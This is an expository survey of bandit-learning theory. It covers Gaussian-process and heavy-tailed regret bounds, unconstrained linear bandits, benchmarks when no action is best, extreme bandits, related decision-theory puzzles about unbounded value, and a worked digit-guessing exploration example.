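The GP-UCB algorithm models the reward function as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at different actions are jointly normal, with correlations given by a kernel. It plays the action that maximizes the predicted mean reward plus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) introduced the algorithm and gave the first sublinear regret bounds for bandit problems modeled this way.

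A bound of d√T would be useless with infinitely many features, so the bound has to depend on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. Each eigenvalue measures how much one independent pattern can contribute to the reward function. Patterns with eigenvalues below about 1/T contribute too little to matter within T rounds. If the i-th eigenvalue is about i^(−p), roughly T^(1/p) patterns matter.

Up to logarithmic factors, this number is the information gain γ, the most information that T noisy rewards can provide about the function. It replaces the dimension, and the best methods have regret of order √(γT).

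For the Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are, p = 1 + 2ν/d. With d = 2, ν = 2.5 and T = 1,000,000, about 52 patterns remain, and √(γT) is about 7,200. In general, √(γT) grows as T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves a lower bound that matches this rate.

The original analysis of GP-UCB gave a regret bound of only γ√T. With six settings and the same ν, this bound grows faster than T, so it does not rule out linear regret. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) shows that the weak bound is largely due to the analysis, and that GP-UCB with suitably strong regularisation has sublinear regret for Matérn kernels.

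For the squared-exponential kernel, which describes much smoother functions, Scarlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of √(T·(log T)^(d/2)). *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) improves this bound, but so far only for actions on the surface of a sphere.

These rates require a compact set of actions. Under most common kernels, the rewards of distant actions are almost unrelated, so the number of patterns to learn grows roughly in proportion to the volume of the set. On an unbounded set, there is always a region so far from the actions already tried that their rewards give almost no information about it.

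Even then, the norm bound limits mean rewards to B if k(x, x) is at most 1 for every action. The benchmark is then finite, but the best region may be impossible to find in time, as on the real line. If the reward function is instead a random draw from the Gaussian process, it usually has no upper limit on an unbounded set, and distant regions behave much like new draws from a normal reservoir.

*Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) studies action sets too large to search within the available number of trials. Its bounds remain informative in that case, but they do not guarantee that the learner will come close to the best action.

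### Heavy tails and structure

For smooth rewards, discretisation also works with heavy tails if the learner runs robust UCB on the grid. Balancing the discretisation error T/K against the robust rate K^(ε/(1+ε))·T^(1/(1+ε)) gives regret of order T^((1+ε)/(1+2ε)), which is T^(2/3) at ε = 1 and T^(3/4) at ε = 0.5. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) credits Lu and colleagues (2019) with the optimal rates for heavy-tailed Lipschitz bandits.

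Linear rewards are more difficult, because one extreme reward can distort the estimate of θ and therefore the predicted reward of every action. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, have the best general bounds. They assume that mean rewards and the length of θ are at most 1, and that the noise has a known bound on its moment of order 1 + ε. Their algorithm works in phases:

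1. It chooses how often to sample each remaining action so that the estimates have a small moment of order 1 + ε, even for the action that is hardest to estimate.
2. It samples actions at those frequencies. Each reward gives a crude estimate of θ, and so a crude estimate of every action's mean.
3. For each action, it combines the crude estimates with a robust estimator such as the truncated mean.
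4. It finds the θ that fits these robust estimates best, drops actions that are clearly inferior, and halves the error it will tolerate in the next phase.

The table shows the powers of T and d in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithms. The column for unrelated actions assumes d of them.

| ε | Power of T | Power of d, unrelated actions | Power of d, linear (lower bound) | Power of d, linear (upper bound) |
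|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

A linear problem with d features is harder than a problem with d unrelated actions because it can contain many separate decisions. In the lower-bound construction, the learner makes d choices between two options in every round. Each wrong choice lowers the mean reward by Δ, but the learner sees only one noisy reward for all d choices.

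At ε = 1, the learner cannot reliably detect a difference of about 1/√T within T rounds, so it may get a constant fraction of the d choices wrong throughout and have regret on the order of d√T. With d unrelated actions, the learner only has to find the best one, and regret is about √(dT). For d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, these rates are 100,000 and 10,000, a factor of 10 apart. At ε = 0.5, where tails are heavier, they are about 215,000 and 46,400, and the proven gap falls to a factor of about 4.6.

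Several earlier papers treated a higher rate, d·T^(1/(1+ε)), as optimal for linear bandits. Tajdini and colleagues trace this to a lower bound proved using rewards whose moments grew with d. That lower bound is correct, but it does not apply when the moments are bounded by a constant. They conjecture that their own lower bound gives the true rate, and their algorithm matches it for some shapes of action set.

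For n actions, the upper bound is √d·(log n)^(ε/(1+ε))·T^(1/(1+ε)). The lower bound replaces √d with d^(ε/(1+ε)), apart from a factor involving log d. It holds for n between d and about 2^(d/4). The two bounds match at ε = 1, up to logarithmic factors.

The same algorithm works with kernels. For a Matérn kernel on [0, 1]^d, its regret is of order

T^(1 − (ε/(1+ε))·(2ν/(2ν+d))),

which is sublinear for every ε above 0. With d = 2, ν = 2.5 and ε = 0.5, the exponent is 0.76. The lower bound is 0.74, while the best earlier upper bound was 1.12, which is worse than the trivial limit.

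### Unbounded actions and unbounded rewards

The main positive result without a limit on actions or mean rewards is for unconstrained bandit linear optimisation. In each round, the learner chooses any vector w of d numbers, an adversary chooses a loss vector ℓ of length at most G, and the learner sees only its total loss, ⟨ℓ, w⟩. For example, w could represent stakes on d bets, where a negative stake is a bet the other way and the learner sees only its total gain or loss.

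There is usually no best action in hindsight, because doubling any profitable action w doubles the profit. The learner therefore compares itself with every fixed vector u. Its regret against the comparator u is its total loss minus the total loss from playing u in every round. A comparator-adaptive bound holds for all u simultaneously and grows with the length ‖u‖, so the learner does not have to decide in advance how large an action to compete with.

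Playing the zero vector incurs no loss, so regret against u = 0 is the learner's total loss. The algorithms keep this loss below about b in expectation, where the user chooses b, by increasing their bets only as earlier gains allow. Suppose there is one bet, G = 1, and the learner always stakes 5% of its current funds, starting from 100. It can never lose more than 100. If every unit staked earns 0.1 per round, its funds grow by 0.5% per round and reach about 14,700 after 1,000 rounds. The actual algorithms adjust the fraction to the data.

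**Separating scale and direction.** van der Hoeven, Cutkosky and Luo (2020), in *Comparator-Adaptive Convex Bandits*, gave the first bandit algorithms of this kind. For linear losses, one part of the algorithm chooses a direction z of length at most 1, another chooses a scale v, and the learner plays w = v·z. If it plays at scale 5 and loses 2, the loss per unit is 0.4, so at scale 10 it would have lost 4. One observation therefore reveals the loss at every scale, and the learner has to explore only directions. The regret is of order

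1 + ‖u‖·d·G·√T, up to logarithms.

A better method for choosing directions reduces d to √d. For losses that are convex but not linear, van der Hoeven and colleagues prove a weaker rate of ‖u‖·G·√d·T^(3/4), which requires the learner to know the loss from playing zero.

**The perturbation algorithm.** Jacobsen, Baudry and colleagues (2026), in *A Perturbation Approach to Unconstrained Linear Bandits*, turn the bandit problem into one in which the learner appears to see the whole loss vector. In each round, their algorithm, PABLO, does the following:

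1. A standard algorithm for fully observed linear losses proposes a vector w, based on past estimates of the loss vectors.
2. The learner picks one of the d coordinates at random, and a random sign.
3. It changes that coordinate of w by r = √d·‖w‖ in the chosen direction and plays the result. If w is zero, it uses a small positive r instead.
4. It observes its loss y. Its estimate of the loss vector is d·y/r in the chosen coordinate, with the chosen sign, and 0 in all others.
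5. It passes this estimate to the standard algorithm.

Suppose d = 4, w = (3, 4, 0, 0) and the unknown loss vector is (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0). Then ‖w‖ = 5 and r = 10. If the learner picks the first coordinate with a plus sign, it plays (13, 4, 0, 0) and its loss is 0.5, so it estimates that coordinate of the loss vector as 4·0.5/10 = 0.2. With a minus sign, it plays (−7, 4, 0, 0) and its loss is −1.5, so its estimate is −4·(−1.5)/10 = 0.6. These estimates average 0.4, but the learner picks the first coordinate only a quarter of the time and estimates it as 0 otherwise, so the expected estimate is 0.1, the true value.

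The perturbation in this example is twice as long as w, but it adds nothing to the expected loss because the losses are linear and the two signs cancel out. Removing the limit on actions makes estimation easier. A learner confined to a bounded set would need smaller perturbations near the edge, so it would have to divide by a smaller r, which would make its estimates larger and noisier. Without the limit, the estimates never exceed 2dG in length, and their mean square is at most 2dG².

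If the length of the comparator is fixed before play begins, the expected regret is of order

b + ‖u‖·G·√(dT),

up to logarithms, including one that grows with ‖u‖/b. With d = 4, G = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the main term is 2,000·‖u‖. If a fixed vector u would have gained 0.01·‖u‖ per round, or 10,000·‖u‖ in total, the learner gains at least about 8,000·‖u‖, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The bound is worse by a factor of √d if the comparator's length can depend on what happened during play, because the learner must then rely on the maximum length of its estimates instead of their mean square. Such dependence arises naturally because the most demanding comparator is longer when the losses happen to favour one direction. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that earlier papers implicitly assumed that the length was fixed in advance. In their analysis, adapting the scale-and-direction method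 to this case gives a rate of (dT)^(2/3).

The budget b limits only the expected loss, and the perturbations can make the loss in a single run larger than b. A second version of the algorithm also limits the loss in a single run, but the limit is of order d·b·log(T/δ) and holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. A user who must keep the loss below a certain amount should therefore set b well below that amount.

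Capping the loss unavoidably adds some regret. For G = 1, any algorithm that never loses more than b in total has regret of at least (1/3)·‖u‖·√(T·log(‖u‖√T/b)) on some sequence of losses, unless ‖u‖ is extremely large. Jacobsen and colleagues also prove that learning a direction within the unit ball adds regret of about √(dT) when T is large compared with d. They conjecture that the best possible regret combines the two rates, but proving this would require a single sequence of losses that makes both tasks hard at once, and no one has constructed one.

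The cap on losses also makes it possible to compete with a comparator that changes over time. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (Rumi, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) runs several differently tuned algorithms and plays a randomly chosen one in each round. Each badly tuned algorithm can lose only a small amount, so the combination does nearly as well as the best one. Against a comparator that changes s times, regret is of order √(d(1 + s)T), and the learner doesn't need to know s.

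The result assumes that ℓ has length at most G, which bounds the reward per unit of action. Rewards are unbounded only because actions are, so these guarantees do not cover heavy-tailed rewards per unit. Rewards must also be linear in the action. If doubling the action less than doubles the reward, the learner can no longer deduce the loss at one scale from the loss at another, and the perturbations add to the regret.

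These results are an exception to a 2024 statement by Arumugam and colleagues that unbounded rewards "seem to not be a topic of study in the traditional bandit literature". Van der Hoeven and colleagues had studied unconstrained linear bandits, whose rewards are unbounded in the same sense, four years earlier. The statement is more accurate for problems without linear structure. The linear results guarantee good performance against each fixed vector, while Arumugam and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy outperforms in the long run.

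### How a wrong structural assumption shows in the data

If the assumed structure is wrong, the learner can lose a constant amount of reward per round while its predictions look accurate. Suppose three actions, x = 0, 0.5 and 1, have true mean rewards of 0, 1 and 0.8, and the learner assumes that the mean is θ·x. As long as its highest plausible θ is positive, x = 1 looks best, so it never tries x = 0.5. It estimates θ at about 0.8, which matches the mean reward of x = 1, but it loses 0.2 per round compared with playing x = 0.5, or 200,000 over 1,000,000 rounds.

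*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that standard linear methods can have linear regret when the model's errors are arbitrary, but can still have logarithmic regret if the error for each action is at most a small multiple of that action's gap. This condition requires the model to be exactly right about the best action, whereas in the example it predicts 0.4 for an action with a mean of 1.

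The remedy is to choose actions at random in a small share of the rounds and compare their average rewards with the predictions. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then 100 trials of x = 0.5 give an average near 1 with a standard error of 0.1, so the prediction of 0.4 is about six standard errors too low. As trials accumulate, such differences shrink if the model is correct but settle at a fixed size if it is wrong, often with the same sign across a range of actions.

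Each structure also has checks of its own:

- **Smoothness:** if two actions 0.01 apart have average rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.02, the Lipschitz constant cannot be 1. A narrow peak between the tried actions would leave no trace, however.
- **Linear rewards:** an estimate of θ that is clearly longer than S means that S is too small.
- **Kernels:** if far more than the expected share of new rewards fall outside the prediction intervals, the kernel may assume too much smoothness or the noise level may be too low.
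- **Unconstrained actions:** a loss greater than G times the length of the action disproves the bound G. If the average gain per unit falls as the stakes rise, the rewards are not linear.

These checks are less reliable when rewards have heavy tails. Comparing robust estimates keeps one extreme reward from making a correct model look wrong, but it cannot reveal large rewards that have not yet appeared.

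## Choosing a benchmark when no action is best

Regret can be defined without a best action, as long as the mean rewards have a finite upper limit. Suppose the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and the learner already knows all their means. If action k has a mean of 1 − 1/k, every action is worse than the next, but the learner can still measure its regret against the upper limit of 1. A learner that plays action 2^t in round t loses 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1 in total. It can make this total as small as it likes by starting with a higher-numbered action and doubling the number each round.

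If action k has a mean of k instead, always playing action 2,000 earns twice as much as always playing action 1,000, yet both policies have infinite regret. (A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions.)

Discounting future rewards does not always keep their total finite. With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward t rounds from now counts γ^t times as much as one received now. If no action's mean reward exceeds R, the expected discounted total is at most R/(1 − γ), but without such a limit it can be infinite.

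Suppose an agent can spend each round either training, which earns nothing but raises its wage by 20%, or working, which pays the current wage. Finding a better action in a bandit likewise raises what the agent can earn later, though this example is not strictly a bandit because training changes the agent's situation. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the agent works in every tenth round, its wage is multiplied by 5.2 between working rounds and the discount by 0.35. Each discounted payment is therefore worth 1.8 times the last, and the total is infinite. Working in every fifth round also gives an infinite total, because each discounted payment is worth 1.22 times the last. As Arumugam and colleagues note, many policies can have infinite discounted reward, so the total cannot rank them.

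### Three substitutes for regret

Arumugam and colleagues define a policy's regret relative to a reference policy as its expected total reward over T rounds minus the reference's. Despite the name, larger values are better. For a given T, this measure can rank any policies whose expected totals are finite. Changing the reference shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so it does not affect the ranking.

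Beating the reference is informative only if the reference is a serious alternative, such as the system already in use. If action k has mean reward k, always playing action 2 beats always playing action 1 by T in expectation over T rounds, even though every later action has a higher mean. Other benchmarks also replace the missing best action. Quantile regret uses a fixed quantile, and comparator-adaptive regret uses every fixed vector.

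**The best return at a fixed horizon** is the highest expected total reward that any policy can reach in T rounds. Suppose the wage starts at 0, each round of training raises it by 1 instead of 20%, and rewards are not discounted. An agent that trains for N rounds and then works for the rest earns N(T − N). The best choice is N = T/2, which earns T²/4. The table gives the total reward of several policies.

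| Policy | T = 20 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for 10 rounds, then work | 100 | 900 | 9,900 |
| Train for 50 rounds, then work | 0 | 2,500 | 47,500 |
| Alternate between training and working | 55 | 1,275 | 125,250 |
| Best policy for that horizon | 100 | 2,500 | 250,000 |

The benchmark is finite here because training takes time. If the agent could choose any wage immediately, the best return would be infinite even for one round. An agent that doesn't know the horizon also can't use the benchmark to choose a policy, since a different policy is best at each horizon.

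**Overtaking optimality.** This criterion needs no horizon. Let V_π(T) be the expected total reward of policy π over T rounds. Policy π is overtaking optimal if, for every other policy π′,

lim inf (V_π(T) − V_π′(T)) ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

π may fall behind for a while, but in the limit no other policy keeps or repeatedly regains a lead over it. The discounted form multiplies each reward by its discount before adding them up. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, this form agrees with maximising the discounted total, but it can also rank policies whose totals are infinite. In the example with 20% raises, working in every tenth round overtakes working in every fifth.

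Overtaking comparisons cannot rank two policies when each one's running total repeatedly passes the other's. If one policy's total stays at 0 and another's alternates between 1 and −1, neither is at least as good as the other in the limit. Overtaking comparisons also ignore how long an advantage takes to appear. Training for a million rounds before starting work eventually overtakes training for only ten, but it earns nothing during those million rounds.

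### A problem with no overtaking-optimal policy

Arumugam and colleagues warn that an overtaking-optimal policy may not exist. The undiscounted wage example, with raises of 1, shows how this can happen:

1. Suppose a policy works in some round and trains in the next. Swapping those two rounds means that the agent works at a wage 1 higher, and its later wages are unchanged. Its total is then 1 higher at every later horizon.
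2. A policy that never trains straight after working must either train for some number of rounds N and then work forever, or train forever. Training for N + 1 rounds overtakes the former, and the latter earns nothing.

Every policy therefore has another that overtakes it. Randomising does not help, because the same changes improve any random mixture of these policies.

With γ = 0.9, this problem has a best policy, which is to train for nine rounds and then work, because a tenth raise would only just make up for the delay. If each raise is 20%, however, swapping a working round with the training round after it multiplies the value of the working round's payment by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so every policy can once again be improved, even with discounting.

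Bounded rewards do not guarantee an optimal policy either. When action k has a known mean of 1 − 1/k, no policy is optimal because choosing a higher-numbered action in the first round always gives a small but permanent lead. Arumugam and colleagues' claim that bounded rewards guarantee an optimal policy even with infinitely many actions is therefore too strong. With bounded rewards and discounting, an optimal policy exists if the agent has only finitely many distinct choices in each round. The reservoir model satisfies this condition because untried actions are interchangeable.

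If no policy is optimal, a workable goal may be to guarantee a share of the best return possible at each fixed horizon. In the undiscounted wage example, alternating between training and working earns about half of the best possible total at every long horizon. No policy can guarantee a larger share at every long horizon, because the training needed for a longer horizon reduces earnings at shorter ones.

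### When only the largest reward counts

Some searches need only one excellent result. A programmer who restarts a search heuristic many times, for example, keeps only the best solution. Cicirello and Smith introduced this objective in 2005 as the max K-armed bandit. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, a conference paper whose preprint appeared only in 2026, define extreme regret as

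max over actions a of E[largest of T rewards from a] − E[largest reward the learner finds in T rounds].

The action with the highest mean may be a poor choice for this objective. Suppose one action gives normally distributed rewards with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Another gives Pareto rewards with P(X > x) = x^(−2) for x ≥ 1, so its mean is only 2. The expected largest reward is:

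| Number of trials | Normal action | Pareto action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 177 |

The best action thus depends on the horizon, even though both distributions are fixed.

**Pareto-type assumptions.** Carpentier and Valko assume that every action's rewards satisfy

|P(X > x) − C·x^(−α)| ≤ C′·x^(−α(1+β)) for x ≥ 0,

with α greater than 1. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and a larger β means that the tail approaches an exact Pareto tail faster. The largest of T rewards is then about (CT)^(1/α)·Γ(1 − 1/α) on average, where Γ is the gamma function. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates α and C for each action, computes an optimistic value of this expression, and plays the action with the highest value. The learner must know a positive lower bound b on β, because no method can reliably estimate β from data.

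They prove that extreme regret, as a share of the best action's expected largest reward, falls at least as fast as T^(−b/((b+1)α)) for large T, where α is the parameter for the best action. With b = 1 and α = 2, the bound is T^(−1/4), or about 10% at T = 10,000, ignoring constants. Absolute regret could still grow like T^(1/4), because the largest reward grows like √T.

*Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) improves the analysis and shows that the regret itself goes to zero when b exceeds 1/α. It also shows that the same guarantee holds for a much simpler learner, which tries every action equally often and then commits to the one with the highest optimistic value. For b = 1, the theory sets the number of trials per action at a constant times (log T)^6. Ignoring the constant, this exceeds T until T reaches about 24 million, so the guarantee applies only at very long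 horizons.

*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2016) proves that no policy can guarantee vanishing extreme regret without tail assumptions. The proof is for a learner that wants the lowest cost, where all costs lie between 0 and 1. With bounded outcomes, Carpentier and Valko's regret goes to zero for any policy that keeps trying every action, so Nishihara and colleagues measure time instead. They count the rounds the learner needs to match, on average, the lowest cost that the best single action achieves in T rounds, and divide that count by T.

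A learner that plays K actions in turn never needs more than K times as long. By the theorem, for every policy there are K distributions for which the corresponding factor comes arbitrarily close to K, or exceeds it, at infinitely many horizons. In the worst case, therefore, no policy does better in the long run than taking turns.

The construction is easiest to follow with two actions:

1. Almost every cost is 1. One action also gives a cost of 1/16 with probability 1/16. One action gives a cost of 1/65,536 with probability 1/65,536. Still lower costs follow, each vastly rarer than the last.
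2. A separate fair coin toss decides which action can give each low cost.
3. Over about 727,000 rounds, the best action is the one that can give 1/65,536, since this cost will almost certainly appear. Until it does, the learner has essentially no evidence about which action that is. It can do no better than divide its rounds equally, so it needs about twice as long.
4. The same problem arises at every lower cost. For any policy, some sequence of coin tosses defeats it infinitely often.

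The next cost in the sequence is below 10^(−43), and its horizon is about 10^45 rounds. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee in the limit but does not show that learning fails at practical horizons.

Achab and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about unbounded rewards, but the proof does not use unbounded rewards. The idea still carries over if we replace each low cost c with a reward of 1/√c, and the cost of 1 with a reward of 0, so that the rare rewards are 4, 256 and so on. In 65,536 rounds, the better action gives an expected largest reward of about 162. Averaged over the coin tosses, no learner's expected largest reward can exceed about 103. A shortfall of more than a third remains at every later level, so extreme regret, as Carpentier and Valko define it, does not vanish either, even as a share of the best action's result.

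Even the best single action can be too weak a benchmark. In a two-round example from Nishihara and colleagues, one action always costs 1/2, and the other costs 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. The expected lowest cost is 1/2 if the first action is played twice, 9/16 if the second is played twice, and 3/8 if each is played once.

In the impossibility construction, the actions alternate in the lead forever. Later algorithms succeed by assuming that one action eventually stays ahead. This assumption is weaker than those of earlier algorithms, and it removes the need to estimate a Pareto tail.

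*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) introduces Max-Median, an algorithm that corrects for unequal numbers of trials. If the learner has tried one action 1,000 times and another 10 times, Max-Median compares the first action's 100th-largest reward with the second action's largest. It usually plays the action with the higher value and otherwise explores at random, with a probability that falls over time. When one action has a strictly heavier tail than all the others, extreme regret goes to zero for exponential-type tails. For Pareto-type tails, the regret becomes negligible relative to the best action's result, and it goes to zero if the best action's β exceeds 1/α.

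*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) adapts the median of means. The learner splits each action's rewards into batches, takes the largest reward in each batch, and compares actions by the median of these maxima. In the simplest version, the learner uses about (log T)² batches of log T rewards per action, then commits to the action with the highest median. For T = 10,000, this is about 85 batches of 9.

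The guarantee requires a dominant action. For each rival, there must be a constant C greater than 1 such that the dominant action's rewards exceed every sufficiently high level at least C times as often as the rival's do. If the largest reward from the dominant action also grows regularly enough, extreme regret goes to zero. The learner cannot check dominance from its data because the condition concerns rewards larger than any observed.

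### Unbounded value in decision theory

Philosophers have studied similar problems that involve no learning. In a puzzle John Pollock published in 1983, an immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves every day. Opening the bottle tomorrow is always better than opening it today, but a person who always waits for this reason never drinks the wine.

The argument fails because waiting today does not lead to drinking tomorrow if the person will wait again tomorrow. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) reply this way to a related puzzle in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. A man in Purgatory can spend one day in Hell to earn two later days in Heaven. God repeats the offer before he can collect, he accepts every time, and he stays in Hell forever. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. An agent that can always improve by waiting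 should likewise compare complete plans, including when it will collect its reward.

Comparing plans rules out waiting forever, but it does not identify a best day to open the wine. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that a problem with no best option has no single right answer. They consider a person who can choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life has an upper limit, a long enough lifespan comes close to it, just as an action with a large k comes close to the limit of 1 when action k has mean 1 − 1/k. If the value grows in proportion to length, there is no upper limit, so the person can only rank the lifespans, each of which is worse than any longer one.

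**Binding.** Their main example has bounded value. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take any she likes, but God expels her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. For each piece, taking it is better than leaving it, whatever she does with the others. Yet if she applies this reasoning to every piece, she takes them all and God expels her.

If Eve can bind herself to a plan, she can take the first million pieces and stop. If she cannot, and is sure that her present choice will not affect later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Even if she can commit to stopping, an independent one-in-ten-million chance of breaking that commitment at each later piece means that she will almost certainly take infinitely many.

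This defence relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it brings disaster only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle and argues that it has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that someone in Eve's position is open to a money pump, a series of individually attractive trades that leaves the agent worse off. Agents who can be money-pumped usually have inconsistent preferences, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

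Whichever side is right about rationality, an agent that reconsiders in every round whether to wait may never collect anything. Its designer can avoid this by fixing a stopping time or a schedule in advance.

Randomising the stopping time creates another problem when utility is unbounded. Suppose the wine is worth 2^n on day n, and its owner tosses a coin each day and opens the bottle at the first tails. The wine is then worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on, so the plan's expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. This is the St Petersburg gamble. The plan has a higher expected value than opening the bottle on any fixed day, and the owner eventually drinks the wine with probability 1.

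Waiting one extra day after the first tails doubles every possible outcome, but both plans have infinite expected value. We can show that the later plan is better by comparing the plans outcome by outcome, but not by comparing their expected values. Goodsell (2023) makes the same point in *Unbounded Utility* about adding 1 to every prize.

He also points out that the St Petersburg gamble is better than every outcome it can produce. When the coin comes up tails on day n, the wine is worth only 2^n, while a new series of tosses has infinite expected value. An owner who is free to reconsider will start again every time and never drink, so randomising does not remove the need for binding.

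Some theorists avoid these problems by placing an upper limit on utility. Goodsell objects with an argument from Vann McGee. If the value of additional happy lives has a limit, then for a large enough n, n lives already come very close to it. An agent facing a fair coin toss must choose between two improvements. If the coin lands heads, the first gives an extra chocolate bar to a person who lives alone in the world. If it lands tails, the second saves 100n people instead of n. A bounded utility function favours the chocolate, which Goodsell considers absurd.

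Richard Jeffrey argued that nobody has the unlimited funds needed to offer the St Petersburg gamble. Goodsell answers that the prizes need not be guaranteed, because the expected value can still be infinite or undefined if the chance of payment falls slowly enough as the prize grows.

In *Decision Theory Unbound* (first published in 2023; journal issue 2024), Goodsell argues that unbounded utility is compatible with a satisfactory decision theory. He keeps the standard treatment of gambles with finitely many outcomes but gives up some principles for infinite gambles, such as Leonard Savage's requirement that a gamble's value lie between the values of its possible outcomes. He proves that the remaining principles are consistent, but there is still no best stopping time in a problem where every stopping time can be improved.

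Unlike the owner of a single bottle, an agent that earns rewards repeatedly can collect some of them while it continues to improve. In the discounted wage example with 20% raises, it can work every tenth round and never stop training. Working every twentieth round overtakes that policy, and working every fortieth round overtakes both, but an agent that never works earns nothing.

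## Deciding when to stop exploring: the digit-guessing example

In the wage example, the agent knows that a round of training will raise its pay. An exploring learner usually doesn't know whether its next attempt will find anything, and failed attempts can lose it a lot of reward. Arumugam and colleagues constructed a bandit problem with this kind of uncertainty and use it to argue that when rewards are unbounded, an agent should explore forever and choose at random when to do so. Calculation supports never permanently stopping exploration, provided that play has no known end and the agent does not discount the future too heavily, but it does not support the need to randomise.

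### The environment

In this example, a student wants to learn the digits of π from an unscrupulous geometry teacher. Each day, the student may guess a sequence of digits of any length. The teacher pays the student if the sequence matches the start of π exactly, but the student pays the teacher if it contains any mistake. Both payments rise with the length of the sequence.

The formal version replaces π with an unknown infinite sequence of positive integers, which can be larger than 9 but are still called digits here. An action is a finite sequence of any length k. Its reward is

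- α^k if it matches the first k digits;
- −((α + 1)/(τ − 1))·α^(k−1) if it does not.

The learner knows the constants α and τ, both greater than 1. The empty sequence is always correct and gives a reward of 1. A single trial shows whether a sequence is correct.

The learner's prior treats the digits as independent draws from a geometric distribution with mean τ. With τ = 4, a digit is 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 3/16, 3 with probability 9/64, and so on. The distribution is memoryless, so if the learner has ruled out 1, 2 and 3, the probability that the digit is 4 is again 1/4. A learner that tries the candidates in increasing order therefore has the same chance of success, 1/τ, at every attempt, and needs τ attempts per digit on average.

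The figures below use α = 2 and τ = 4, values that the paper also uses. A correct sequence of k digits then pays 2^k, and a wrong one costs 2^(k−1). Suppose the hidden sequence begins 2, 1, 3. A learner that explores in every round has the following results:

| Round | Guess | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | −4 | 1 |
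| 5 | 2, 1, 2 | −4 | −3 |
| 6 | 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 5 |

Playing the empty sequence six times would have earned 6. But this learner can now earn 8 in every later round.

Let x be the reward for the longest sequence the learner knows to be correct. Exploiting earns x. Exploring, by adding a guess for the next digit, pays 2x with probability 1/4 and costs x with probability 3/4, so it earns

(1/4)·2x − (3/4)·x = −x/4

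on average. For other values of α and τ, the average is −x/τ. Exploring therefore always has a negative expected reward in the current round. In return, it doubles x with probability 1/4, which multiplies the expected value of x by 1.25.

Guessing two new digits at once is worse on both counts. The guess is right with probability 1/16, gives an average reward of about −1.6x, and multiplies the expected value of x by only about 1.19. Arumugam and colleagues argue that learning the digits in order beats guessing N digits at once if N is large. Most of their analysis is limited to two options, exploiting and trying the next digit, as are the calculations below.

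### Three theorems and a conjecture

The paper's argument for randomising starts from what happens when rewards are bounded and the learner discounts the future. An optimal policy can then choose each action from the learner's current knowledge alone. Exploiting teaches the learner nothing new, so if exploiting is optimal today, it is optimal on every later day too. Arumugam and colleagues argue that this reasoning can fail badly if rewards are unbounded, and they state three theorems about the digit-guessing problem:

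1. A learner that always explores is never discounted-overtaking optimal, which means that some other policy keeps or repeatedly regains a lead over it.
2. A learner that stops exploring is never discounted-overtaking optimal either.
3. For every finite horizon T, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that exploiting with probability p in each round, and exploring otherwise, earns at least as much as any other policy in expected total reward over T rounds.

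They also conjecture that, as T grows, the best p approaches (α + 1)/(α + τ). With α = 2 and τ = 4, this is 0.5, so the learner would explore in half of all rounds forever.

The proof of the first theorem compares a learner that always explores with one that finds a single digit and then exploits it. Without discounting, the first learner's expected total is 1 − 1.25^T, or about −86 after 20 rounds. With discounting, the proof assigns a finite value to a divergent series, but its conclusion is correct because the first learner's expected losses still grow without limit.

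The proof of the second theorem compares learners that find N digits and then exploit forever, and shows that a learner with a larger N eventually does better. Suppose a learner explores for one more round just before it stops. It gives up x in that round and loses another x/4 on average, for a total expected loss of 1.25x. The extra exploration raises the expected reward of every later round by x/4, so the learner recovers the loss after five more rounds and gains from every round after that.

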